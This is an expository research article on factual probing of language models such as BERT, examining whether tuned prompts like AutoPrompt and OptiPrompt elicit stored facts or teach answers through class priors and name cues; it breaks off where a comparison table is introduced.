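# Separating elicitation from teaching in factual knowledge probing

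## How factual probes work and what they are meant to measure

A factual probe tests how many facts a language model has stored. The tester gives the model a question or an unfinished sentence, compares the output with a known answer, repeats this for hundreds or thousands of facts, and reports the share of right answers. The tester wants this score to reflect only what the model has stored. But if the tester tuned the query on example facts or placed worked examples before it, some of the right answers may come from the tuning or the examples.

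### Masked prediction and the cloze query

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. It uses a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts tokens in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually occurred in the text more probable. Anything the model learns about Dante or Florence is a by-product of getting better at predicting text that mentions them.

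BERT, the Google model used in most of the early probing studies, learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas most current models predict the next token from the ones before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the network to predict them. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a marker, written [MASK], and either swapped the rest for random tokens or left them unchanged. The training text came from English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). The smaller version of the model, BERT-base, has 110 million weights.

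BERT's pretraining exercise resembles the cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank test that dates from 1953. A cloze query is a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in [MASK]". Because this is the same form BERT saw in pretraining, a tester can use it without changing the model's weights. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the tester checks which token has the highest.

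### The LAMA benchmark

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the LAMA ("language model analysis") benchmark from such queries to test whether a pretrained model could stand in for a knowledge base. A knowledge base is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). By their definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact.

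LAMA draws on four sources, but later work mostly uses one of them, a set of facts from Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. This set has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, such as place of birth, native language and "capital of", with at most 1,000 facts per relation. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, a sentence with a slot for the subject and a slot for the object. They kept only facts whose object is a single token, which excludes answers like New York City. Longer answers would have required extra settings for how a model combines tokens, making the models harder to compare. Petroni and colleagues also restricted every model to about 21,000 shared tokens, because the models had different vocabularies and a larger vocabulary makes it harder to rank the right token first.

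The model's answer is the shared token with the highest probability:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o' \in V} P(\text{blank} = o' \mid t_r(s))$$

Here *V* is the shared vocabulary and *t<sub>r</sub>(s)* is the template for relation *r* with subject *s* filled in. The answer counts as correct if it matches the recorded object. When a subject has several true objects, such as a country with several neighbours, Petroni and colleagues removed the other true objects from the candidates before ranking. They calculated accuracy within each relation and then averaged over the 41 relations, so a relation with a couple of hundred facts counts as much as one with nearly a thousand.

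BERT-base scored 31.1%, and a version three times its size scored 32.3%. Always giving each relation's most common object, regardless of the subject, would have scored 22.0%. BERT-base's lead over this constant answer varied widely by type of relation. On the two relations that pair one subject with one object, "capital" and "capital of", BERT-base scored 68.0% and the constant answer 1.8%. On relations where many subjects share an object, such as place of birth, the scores were 32.4% and 23.9%. On relations where both sides can have several partners, such as "shares border with", its lead was less than three points. These leads don't show how many facts a model recalled, because it may recall some that the constant answer gets wrong and miss others that the constant answer gets right.

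All this describes a small model from 2018. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, found 44 datasets for factual probing and still called LAMA the most prominent one for general knowledge, but the models have changed much more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of them when the prompt contained the passage leading up to the fact. Yet the same models could not reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of the facts unless they reasoned first.

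### Four routes to a right answer

Petroni and colleagues themselves cautioned that BERT may not outperform its rivals "for the right reasons". If a model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", at least four things could explain the answer.

One explanation for a correct answer is that the model recalls a stored fact. Training on text that mentions Dante's birth in Florence changed the weights in a way that ties the subject, Dante, to the object, Florence. Petroni and colleagues raise a weaker variant, in which the model may have learned only that the two names often occur together. Such a model would also put Florence after "Dante died in", where the correct answer is Ravenna.

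The model may also have used a name cue, a hint to the answer in the subject's name. "Dante" sounds Italian and Florence is a well-known Italian city, so a guess based on the name will sometimes be right. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. For three more French-speaking actors, it answered Albanian, Spanish and English. In 12% of the LAMA facts the paper examines, the answer is part of the subject's name, as with the Apple Watch and its maker. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna highest, with Rome and Florence almost level. The right answer is Florence, so a slight shift in the probabilities would have made the model's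 answer correct, and the score would not have shown whether it came from recall or from the name.

A model can also answer correctly by relying on the class prior, which is how often each object occurs for a relation, whatever the subject. If a list of subjects consisted largely of Florentine painters and poets, "Florence" would be a good answer for anyone on it, including Dante. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, noticed that French accounts for more than half of the native-language answers in LAMA. When they scored each distinct object separately and averaged the results, so that a common answer weighed no more than a rare one, the score for always giving the most common answer fell from 22.0% to 2.2%.

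The remaining route to a correct answer exists only when the tester trains the probe. Suppose the tester tries many wordings of the query on a thousand people whose birthplaces are on record, and keeps the wording that gets the most right. Those thousand birthplaces are the probe training facts, and the chosen wording is an optimized prompt. It may have scored best because it matches how birthplaces are described in pretraining text. It may also have scored best because it pushes the model towards cities that are common among the thousand, or makes the model rely more on the sound of a surname. In the last two cases, the class prior or the name cue has entered through the probe's training, and a model that held nothing about Dante could still answer "Florence".

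These answers look identical whatever their source, and more than one source can contribute to the same answer. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, list similar strategies and concede that they cannot tell from their analysis which of them produced a particular prediction.

### Elicitation, teaching and the disjoint-facts assumption

Elicitation means getting a model to output a fact it stored during pretraining. Teaching means giving the model, through the probe, information that lets it answer without having stored the fact. The information need not be the answer itself. For example, a tuned prompt that never mentions Dante still teaches if it makes the model pair Italian-sounding names with Italian cities and the model answers "Florence" because of that pairing.

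Elicitation and teaching describe individual answers, so the same optimized prompt can elicit Dante's birthplace from a model and teach it Conti's. Some correct answers are neither elicited nor taught. Suppose a hand-written query gets "Florence" because pretraining left the model with a link between Italian names and Italian cities. The tester supplied nothing, but the model also didn't produce the answer from a stored fact about Dante. A check for teaching will not catch such a guess, so the tester has to screen it out separately.

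For some years researchers thought they had teaching under control because they used prompts instead of an older kind of probe. To test whether a model represents grammar, the older method trained a small classifier on the network's internal vectors to pick out, say, the subject of a verb. A good result was ambiguous, because the classifier might have learned the grammar from its own training examples. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason to prefer prompts, which leave the model unchanged and add few or no parameters that could learn the task. They argued that a prompt gives a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

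Probing for facts also seemed safer than probing for grammar. A classifier trained on enough sentences can learn a rule for finding subjects and apply it to new sentences, but no such rule predicts birthplaces. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help you predict where John Donne was born. The reasoning was that if the probe's training facts and test facts did not overlap, a right answer must have come from the model. Jiang and colleagues gathered about 950 subject-object pairs per relation from Wikidata, none of them in the LAMA set, and Shin and colleagues also excluded every LAMA fact from their training data.

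Zhong and colleagues call this assumption "not warranted" because facts of the same relation share a distribution, in which a few objects recur often and parts of names are associated with particular objects. A prompt tuned on a sample from this distribution can encode these patterns and carry them over to the test without containing any of the test facts.

### Claims that a model knows more than it says

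Suppose a plain query gets 30% of the facts right and a query tuned on a thousand examples gets 45%. The gain shows that the plain query underestimated the model's knowledge only if the facts behind the extra 15 points were in the model's weights before tuning. If tuning supplied those facts, the plain query missed nothing, and the gain measures how much information tuning can add to a prompt from those examples.

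Calderon and colleagues point out that a missing fact calls for more pretraining data or a larger model, whereas a stored fact that the model fails to produce calls for better training afterwards or more computation at the time of answering. For abilities in general, the distinction also matters for security. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent capability using little data and computing power, while an absent one takes more information to install. They note that accuracy does not separate the two cases, because both can start from the same score and both can improve with more training examples. The choice of training method does not distinguish them either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns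 that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself.

The best-known recent claim that models have hidden factual knowledge rests on a trained probe. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers once from the model's output probabilities and once with a linear classifier trained on its internal vectors. The classifier did better for every model and relation, with an average relative gain of 40% that ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

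To attribute that gap to the models, Gekhman and colleagues had to rule out that the classifier had learned the answers elsewhere. Their definition requires that the classifier not be trained on the fact being tested. They chose relations with very many possible answers (spouse, author, record label and manufacturer) and dropped questions that contained the recorded answer. They removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they also removed pairs that would have revealed a test fact in reverse. They trained the classifier mostly on questions the model already answered correctly, so that the classifier would learn to use information the model had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

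These precautions are stronger than disjoint facts alone, and they make teaching a much less likely explanation for the gap. Name cues are harder to rule out. One of the paper's examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question passed the filter because the recorded answer is "Volvo Buses", but it contains "Volvo", which also counts as a correct answer. The output probabilities favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, while the classifier ranked both Volvo answers first. This ranking fits a model that has stored the fact and fails to express it, but a classifier that merely preferred answers that repeat words from the question would have produced it too.

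## Methods that train the query: mined, searched and soft prompts

LAMA's hand-written template for citizenship is "[X] is [MASK] citizen", where [X] is the subject's name. BERT-base got none of 966 citizenship facts right with this template. In one failure reported by Zhong and colleagues, the model answered "Danish" for Jens Evensen, whose country is Norway. An adjective is the natural way to fill the blank, but the recorded answer is a country, so a model that had stored all of these facts could still have scored zero. With "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]", BERT-base scored 41.5%.

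Between 2019 and 2021, several groups responded to failures like this by using example facts to choose the wording. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the query the examples determine. The earliest use the examples only to select from a list of mostly ordinary phrases, while the latest use them to set thousands of numbers that need not correspond to any words. The later methods scored higher, but their prompts could also learn more from the examples.

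### Mining and paraphrasing: LPAQA

Jiang and colleagues suspected that a model may have read a fact in very different words from those in the tester's prompt. If BERT learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence beginning "The birth place of Barack Obama is", it might not complete "Barack Obama was born in" correctly. Their method, LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive), collects many wordings for each relation and uses the probe's training facts to choose among them.

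Some of the wordings come from Wikipedia. The program finds sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known pair and keeps the words between them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "[X] was born in [Y]". This fails on "The capital of France is Paris", because "capital", the word that identifies the relation, comes before both names. For such sentences, the program traces the shortest chain of grammatical links between the names and keeps all the text it spans, which gives "capital of [X] is [Y]".

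Other wordings are paraphrases made by translating a template into German and back. A translation system produces seven German versions of the template, then seven English versions of each. The method then ranks the 49 results by the probability the system assigns to the round trip.

Jiang and colleagues kept 40 templates per relation from each source, tried them on the training facts, and took the one with the most right answers. The best single prompts raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1%. They also combined templates by giving each possible object *o* a score:

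$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log P(\text{blank} = o \mid t_{r,i}(s))$$

Here *t<sub>r,i</sub>* is the *i*-th of *T* templates for relation *r*, and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are positive and add up to one. An optimizer adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the right objects of the training facts. This weighted ensemble reached 39.6%. For 52.6% of the facts, at least one template gave the right answer, though with dozens of attempts per fact, some of those answers will be right by luck.

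Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]" gained 60 points on that relation, and changing "plays in" to "plays at" gained 23 points on sports positions. But Jiang and colleagues also introduced a stricter score that gives every distinct object equal weight. On that score, the best single prompts for BERT-base got 22.8%, the same as the hand-written templates, while the ensemble got 26.6%. So choosing a single prompt by its overall accuracy helped with common objects but didn't raise the average across objects.

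Zhong and colleagues found an example of how this can happen. For offices that people have held, the LPAQA template adds "a" to the hand-written "[X] has the position of [MASK]", making it "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". This change raised the share of subjects for whom BERT predicted "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, although the true share is 27.3%. Accuracy on this relation rose from 8.0% to 16.1%, and the new wording is good English.

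### Searching token by token: AutoPrompt

Jiang and colleagues also tried searching for a prompt directly, but gave up because the search was unstable and often produced unnatural English. Shin and colleagues accepted unnatural English in their method, AutoPrompt, which puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank and uses the same triggers for every subject of a relation. Each trigger starts as a [MASK] token.

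BERT-base represents each input token as a vector of 768 numbers. For a batch of training facts, the algorithm takes one trigger position and computes the gradient there, which is the direction in which a small change to the vector would most increase the log probability of the right objects. It then estimates the effect of putting each vocabulary token *w* in that position from how far the token's vector **w** points in the same direction:

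$$\text{estimate}(w) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\, \nabla \log P(\text{blank} = o \mid \text{prompt})$$

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. So the algorithm shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates, tries each in the prompt on a separate batch, and keeps the best. It repeats this many times and returns the prompt that did best on held-out development facts.

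To keep the search from putting common answers into the prompt, Shin and colleagues barred it from using proper nouns and any token that was the answer to a training fact. With seven triggers, AutoPrompt scored 43.3%. Zhong and colleagues later re-evaluated the released five-trigger prompts and got 42.2%, the figure most comparisons use.

The ban did not stop the prompts from favoring common answers. Zhong and colleagues report that AutoPrompt's query for offices held, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. For six relations, AutoPrompt's queries produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Shin and colleagues had already acknowledged that with unbalanced training data, their prompts often just make the majority answer more likely.

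Shin and colleagues also tested AutoPrompt on facts held out from its training collection, because the LAMA test facts come from a slightly different sample. AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates was 12 points on LAMA and 19 points on the held-out facts. This also suggests that the prompts had learned how often each answer occurs, which would help more on facts from the same collection. There is no obvious reason why prompts that only helped BERT recall what it had stored would benefit from the match, although the hand-written templates may also suit one test set better than the other.

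### Rewriting each query: BERTese

LPAQA and AutoPrompt produce one query, or one set of queries, for a whole relation. Haviv, Berant and Globerson (2021), in *BERTese*, trained a network to reword each query separately. They used two copies of BERT-base. One copy, the rewriter, reads "Dante was born in [MASK]" and outputs a new token for each position, and the other, the predictor, fills in the blank of the rewritten query. Training on Jiang and colleagues' facts changes only the rewriter, which starts out copying its input unchanged. The quantity it minimizes has three parts:

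$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{token}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{mask}}$$

*L*<sub>answer</sub> is low when the predictor gives the right object. *L*<sub>token</sub> measures how far the rewriter's output vectors are from those of real tokens, and is included because the rewriter passes raw vectors to the predictor during training and rounds them to the nearest token only afterwards. *L*<sub>mask</sub> is low when the rewrite has exactly one blank. BERTese scored 38.3% with all three parts and 25.3% without the last two, the latter well below the hand-written templates.

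Most of the published rewrites make tiny changes, such as "was" to "is", "a" to "the", or "airfield" to "airport". Haviv and colleagues conclude that BERT is sensitive to wording differences that mean nothing to a person. That is plausible for "airport", which is a more frequent word than "airfield", but less plausible for their query about the pianist Lubka Kolessa, "lubka kolessa plays [MASK]". BERT got the instrument right only after the rewriter had replaced most of her first name with a marker that BERT uses to separate sentences. Damaging the name should not help BERT recall a fact about her. But piano is the most common instrument in the training facts that Shin and colleagues collected, so a query that made BERT rely less on the name could easily have produced the right answer.

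The rewriter can also learn far more than a five-token prompt because it has as many weights as the model it queries. It sees the subject, so it can treat an Italian name differently from a French one. Haviv and colleagues ran no test that would distinguish this kind of learning from better querying.

### Soft prompts: OptiPrompt and mixtures

AutoPrompt can use only vectors that belong to tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues considered this restriction artificial, since AutoPrompt's queries are unreadable anyway, and dropped it. Their method, OptiPrompt, uses a template of the same shape:

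$$t_r = [\text{X}]\; [\text{V}]_1\, [\text{V}]_2 \dots [\text{V}]_m\; [\text{MASK}]$$

Each [V]<sub>i</sub> can now be any vector of 768 numbers, so a prompt with five of them has 3,840 numbers to adjust. BERT's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent changes the vectors in small steps to reduce the loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(\text{blank} = o_j \mid t_r(s_j))$$

The training set holds *n* facts for relation *r*, and the *j*-th pairs the subject *s<sub>j</sub>* with the object *o<sub>j</sub>*. The loss would be zero if BERT gave every correct object a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Zhong and colleagues used the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected, with 800 per relation for tuning and 200 for development. Five vectors initialized at random scored 47.6%. The best version scored 48.6%. It used the layout of the hand-written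 template and initialized each vector with the embedding of the template word in the same position.

For country of citizenship, the methods with one fixed query per relation arrived at these:

| Method | Query | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | [X] is [MASK] citizen | 0.0 |
| LPAQA | [X] is a citizen of [MASK] | 41.5 |
| AutoPrompt | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK] | 45.8 |
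| OptiPrompt | [X] [V]<sub>1</sub> [MASK] [V]<sub>2</sub>, starting from "is" and "citizen" | 47.1 |

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, tuned many soft prompts for each relation at once. One of their examples is the template "[X] performed until his death in [Y]", which suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Tuning the vectors can weaken "performed" and "his" without deleting them. A second prompt built on "painted" can cover people like Cassatt, and the method learns how much to trust each prompt:

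$$p(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_r} p(t \mid r)\; P_{\text{LM}}(o \mid t, s)$$

The set 𝒯<sub>r</sub> holds the soft prompts for the relation, about 28 on average when Qin and Eisner started from LPAQA's mined templates. Gradient descent tunes the vectors and the weights *p(t | r)* together. A stronger version also adds small adjustments to the prompt's vectors inside every layer of the network. For a six-vector prompt in BERT-base, this raises the number of trainable parameters from about 4,600 to about 60,000.

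The mixture reached 50.7% on BERT-base, the highest score of any method described here. Nearly all of the gain came from tuning the vectors. On the larger BERT, tuning only the weights raised accuracy from 39.4% to 40.0%, while tuning only the vectors raised it to 50.7%. Qin and Eisner also let the weights depend on the subject, so that each person or place could get suitable prompts, but after training the weights did not vary with the subject.

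### Where the gains fall

Zhong and colleagues broke down the BERT-base scores by type of relation, using the best OptiPrompt version:

| Method | All relations (%) | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object | 22.0 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 |
| LPAQA (single prompt) | 34.1 | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 |
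| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 |

On one-to-one relations, the hand-written templates beat every trained query, including OptiPrompt (68.0% to 59.6%). Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for these relations and that a random search has trouble finding them. Another explanation is that there is little to learn from the training examples. Each country has its own capital, so 800 known capitals give almost no information about the next one, and training can improve a query only by making it better at eliciting facts the model already stores.

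But the category contains only two relations, and one accounts for most of the loss. OptiPrompt fell from 73.8% to 56.7% on "capital of", for which Shin and colleagues had only 310 training facts. On "capital", which had 1,000, it fell by less than a percentage point. Place of birth fits the explanation better. It belongs to the many-to-one group, but its most common answers cover only a small share of the facts. No trained query beat the hand-written template, which scored 21.1%.

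The largest gains came on relations with a lopsided distribution of answers. On "continent", where 72% of LAMA's facts have the answer Antarctica, OptiPrompt raised the score from 25.4% to 86.3%. On sports positions, AutoPrompt raised the score from 0.5% to 41.7%, the same as answering "midfielder" every time.

Always naming the most common country would get only about 10% of the citizenship facts right, so a lopsided distribution does not fully explain the 41.5% scored by "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]". Some of the correct answers may come from name cues, since "Jens Evensen" sounds Scandinavian. But BERT had already learned any such link between names and countries, and the new wording only stopped it from answering with adjectives. Repairs like this account for much of LPAQA's improvement. All 41 relations count equally toward the overall score, and the gains on religion, citizenship and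 sports positions, where the hand-written templates scored below 1%, raise it by three points. That equals LPAQA's whole improvement, because the gains and losses on the other 38 relations almost cancel.

### How the researchers read their gains

Most of these groups took a higher score as evidence of more stored knowledge. Jiang and colleagues described their score as a tighter lower bound on what BERT knows. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT holds more facts than previously estimated. Qin and Eisner went furthest, writing that "the implicit factual knowledge in language models was previously underestimated." They added that this knowledge is easy to elicit, because prompts that started from random vectors did nearly as well as those that started from real sentences.

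The result with random starting vectors is weaker support for that reading than it seems. The random prompts scored 0.7% before tuning and 48.1% after, and everything that changed in them came from the training facts. Tuning on those facts could have made the prompts express the right question or favor common answers, and either would raise the score.

Some of the groups checked their gains. Jiang and colleagues tuned ensemble weights on BERT-large and used them on BERT-base, where they scored 40.1%, slightly better than weights tuned on BERT-base itself. The gain is therefore not specific to one network, although a wording that biases one version of BERT towards "bishop" may well bias the other. A second check used the version of LAMA from which Poerner and colleagues had removed facts that could be guessed from names. The hand-written templates scored 21.8% there, compared with 28.7% for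 LPAQA, 31.3% for AutoPrompt and 38.4% for OptiPrompt, so name cues are unlikely to explain the whole gain. This check does not control for the class prior, however, and always giving the most common object scores 23.8% on this subset, more than the hand-written templates.

The most informative of these checks is Qin and Eisner's own, in an appendix. They divided the facts so that no object, such as Florence, was an answer in more than one of the training, development and test sets. A prompt that had learned to favour common training answers would therefore gain nothing from this on the test set. With this split, tuning raised the mined prompts' score on BERT-base from 18.9% to 23.0%, a gain of 4.1 points. With the ordinary split, tuning the same starting prompts had produced a gain of 15 to 17 points.

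Qin and Eisner present the smaller gain as a sign that their method generalizes. The smaller gain does suggest that tuning improves the question to some degree, but also that much of the ordinary gain depends on seeing the test answers during training, paired with other subjects. The 4.1 points may understate elicitation, because a prompt tuned towards one set of answers is at a disadvantage when none of them can be right. They may also overstate it, because some tricks, such as repeating a word from the subject's name, work on unseen answers.

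Zhong and colleagues had the best single-prompt score and were the most sceptical. They doubted that BERT encodes all of the 6.4% more facts that OptiPrompt recovered over AutoPrompt. Some of the gain, they argued, must come from the facts used to train the prompt, because OptiPrompt could get right answers even from networks with random weights. In a 2023 review of the field, Youssef and colleagues still considered it unclear whether optimized prompts improve scores by leaking new knowledge.

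### Rewording without training facts: test-time augmentation

If bad wording were the main problem, rewording alone should help, even without example facts to learn from. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 12,500 Wikidata facts, 500 for each of 25 relations. Its program turns each question into 30 versions, including the original, by replacing words with synonyms, translating the question into another language and back, or deleting short function words. The model answers all 30, and the program adds up the probabilities of identical answers and returns the answer with the highest total. The procedure does not depend on the relation or on any known answer, so it cannot pick up a class prior from probe training facts.

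Accuracy rose for three of the seven models and fell for the other four. The models were versions of T5, a Google model that generates its answer as text, and the largest had 11 billion weights. In one success, T5-11B placed Para District in Africa when asked the original question, but the program's pooled answer was South America, which is correct. In one failure, the 30 versions of "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" produced 18 different answers. Seven versions produced "Erlangen, Germany" and four produced the right answer, Heidelberg, which the model had also given when asked the original question.

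Kamoda and colleagues blame poor paraphrases, one of which began "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?". When they had GPT-3 write the paraphrases and left out one relation that was hard to reword, accuracy rose for every size of T5 except the largest. Pooling had a more consistent effect on confidence, making the models' high-confidence answers right more often.

These results are not directly comparable with the BERT scores, because the models, facts and questions all differ. Averaging over paraphrases is also a weaker method than picking the best paraphrase, which requires knowing some of the answers. Still, rewording without examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, while tuning on 800 examples per relation raised BERT's overall score by more than half.

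### Why optimized prompts are hard to interpret

A few optimized prompts contain words that suggest how they work. AutoPrompt's query for sports positions includes "striker", "baseman" and "defensive", and "consecrated" explains why the model predicts bishops. Soft prompts are harder to interpret. Qin and Eisner looked up the words nearest to the tuned vectors in their prompts for musical instruments and found mostly musical terms that formed no meaningful phrases. They could not explain why such a prompt should make BERT name an instrument.

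*Unnatural language processing* (2023) tested AutoPrompt on OPT-1.3b, a model that predicts the next token. For the relation between a place and its continent, the query "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" beat "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". If the facts in that experiment were as lopsided as LAMA's, "Antarctica" is the most common answer, and the ban on proper nouns would have kept it out of the prompt. The study also compared how models process hand-written, searched and soft prompts internally, and found deep differences at every stage. So machine-made prompts do not seem to work by stating the human question more clearly. The differences do not show whether the model retrieves a stored fact or guesses, and the study leaves open why these prompts do better.

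A strange prompt can still elicit what a model has already learned. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a model has learned to predict flips from two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, and has seen both equally often. The tester wants it to predict like the 70% coin and may first show it ten flips. The best prompt is ten heads, even though the 70% coin would rarely produce that run. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2), and each tail multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 divided by 0.8). Ten heads therefore give odds of about 276,000 to 1, compared with about 340 to 1 for the more natural choice of seven heads and three tails.

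The prompt looks wrong only to someone who does not know about the 20% coin. Nobody has a full description of a real language model's pretraining distribution, so a prompt may look like nonsense and still be the most efficient way to call up something the model has learned. When Wenliang and colleagues tried every possible prompt of up to ten flips on small trained networks, the best-scoring prompt often differed from the theoretical best and changed from one sample of data to the next, because many prompts scored almost equally well. Some of the odd tokens in an AutoPrompt query may be there for the same reason. Wenliang and colleagues caution that binary sequences are a drastic simplification of language. Their coin example also involves no teaching, because the model already knows both coins and the prompt only has to indicate one of them.

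## What can be guessed from the training facts alone

If the probe training facts carry information about the test facts, a simple statistical rule should be able to use some of it without a language model. Zhong and colleagues fitted two such rules to the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected for AutoPrompt and tested both on LAMA. The two sets share no facts, so if knowing one person's birthplace didn't help predict another's, both rules should have failed almost completely.

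A rule that always gives the relation's most common training answer scored 17.3%, lower than the 22.0% for LAMA's own constant-answer baseline. LAMA's baseline takes the most common object from the test facts themselves, and this object sometimes differs from the most common one in the training facts. A Naive Bayes classifier, which combines answer counts with counts of the tokens in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. BERT-base with hand-written templates scored 31.1%, 6.5 points higher than the classifier.

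### How the Naive Bayes rule works

For a relation *r* and a subject whose name has the tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, the rule picks the object *o* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(o) = P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid o)$$

*P(o | r)* is the class prior, the share of the relation's training facts that have *o* as their answer. *P(w | o)* estimates how often a token appears in the names of subjects with that answer:

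$$P(w \mid o) = \frac{\text{count}(o, w) + 1}{\sum_{w' \in V} \left(\text{count}(o, w') + 1\right)}$$

Here count(*o*, *w*) is the number of times token *w* occurs in the names of training subjects whose object is *o*, and *V* is the vocabulary. Adding one to every count, called add-one smoothing, prevents a single token that never occurred with an object from giving that object a score of zero regardless of the other tokens. The rule is "naive" because it treats the tokens as independent once the object is fixed, and so ignores their order.

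A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are 100 training facts for the relation "member of", and the answer is NATO for 40 of them and FIFA for 10. The 40 NATO members are countries with one-token names. The 10 FIFA members have three-token names, in which "Football" occurs nine times and "Association" eight times. "Ghana" occurs in none of these names, and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. For the Ghana Football Association, the rule multiplies these numbers:

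| Factor | FIFA | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 10/100 | 40/100 |
| "Ghana" | 1/1,030 | 1/1,040 |
| "Football" | 10/1,030 | 1/1,040 |
| "Association" | 9/1,030 | 1/1,040 |
| Product | 8.2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |

The rule scores FIFA about 23 times as high as NATO, although NATO is four times as common. It uses no information about Ghana or its football association, only about what appears alongside the word "Football".

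On the real "member of" facts, the most common training answer scored 2.2% and Naive Bayes scored 59.6%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to the link between "football" and FIFA. On "manufacturer", the scores were 8.9% and 62.0%, because Naive Bayes learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

Naive Bayes has to learn each of these pairings separately from the training facts. It gave Honda as the maker of the Porsche Cayenne and Germany as the owner of the Apple Store Online. A predictor that had learned to repeat a word from the subject's name would have got both right, so 24.6% is not an upper limit on what can be guessed from the training facts.

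### Lopsided answers in Wikidata

Guessing the most common training answer works well on relations where one object dominates, such as native language (60% French) and continent (72% Antarctica). This guess is correct for more than half of the test facts on genre and religion, and for between 37% and 47% on the language of a work, sports positions and record labels. These seven of the 41 relations account for about half of the 17.3%.

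These shares reflect which entries Wikidata holds and which of them LAMA kept. *DLAMA* (2023), which introduces a more culturally varied set of test facts, suggests that LAMA's restriction to single-token answers may have skewed it towards Western countries. Ordinary text gives no reason to expect that 72% of places are in Antarctica, so a prompt that favours Antarctica probably got this bias from the training facts. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both made BERT place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

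How easily a relation's answers can be guessed depends on the sample. Gekhman and colleagues call a question easy to guess when the answer comes from a small set and many subjects can share it, so they class manufacturers and record labels as hard. But in LAMA, one label is the answer to 37.5% of the record-label facts, and Naive Bayes predicts most of the manufacturers correctly. Gekhman and colleagues used a different and more strictly filtered set of questions, so their classification may well hold for their own data.

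*Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) compared LAMA with a larger Wikidata sample covering the same 41 relations and found that LAMA overestimates BERT's ability to predict facts. BERT also did worse on relations with more distinct answers. Guessing would produce this pattern, but a larger variety of answers may also be harder to store. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, by Cao, Lin and colleagues, attributes earlier scores mainly to prompts that overfit quirks of the dataset. BEAR, a later probe described in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), was designed to avoid unbalanced answers.

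### Where guessing works and where tuning helps

If tuned prompts gain by learning what these simple rules learn, their gains should be largest where the rules do best. The table sets the accuracy of the two rules beside the points that each kind of optimized prompt gained or lost against the hand-written templates on BERT-base:

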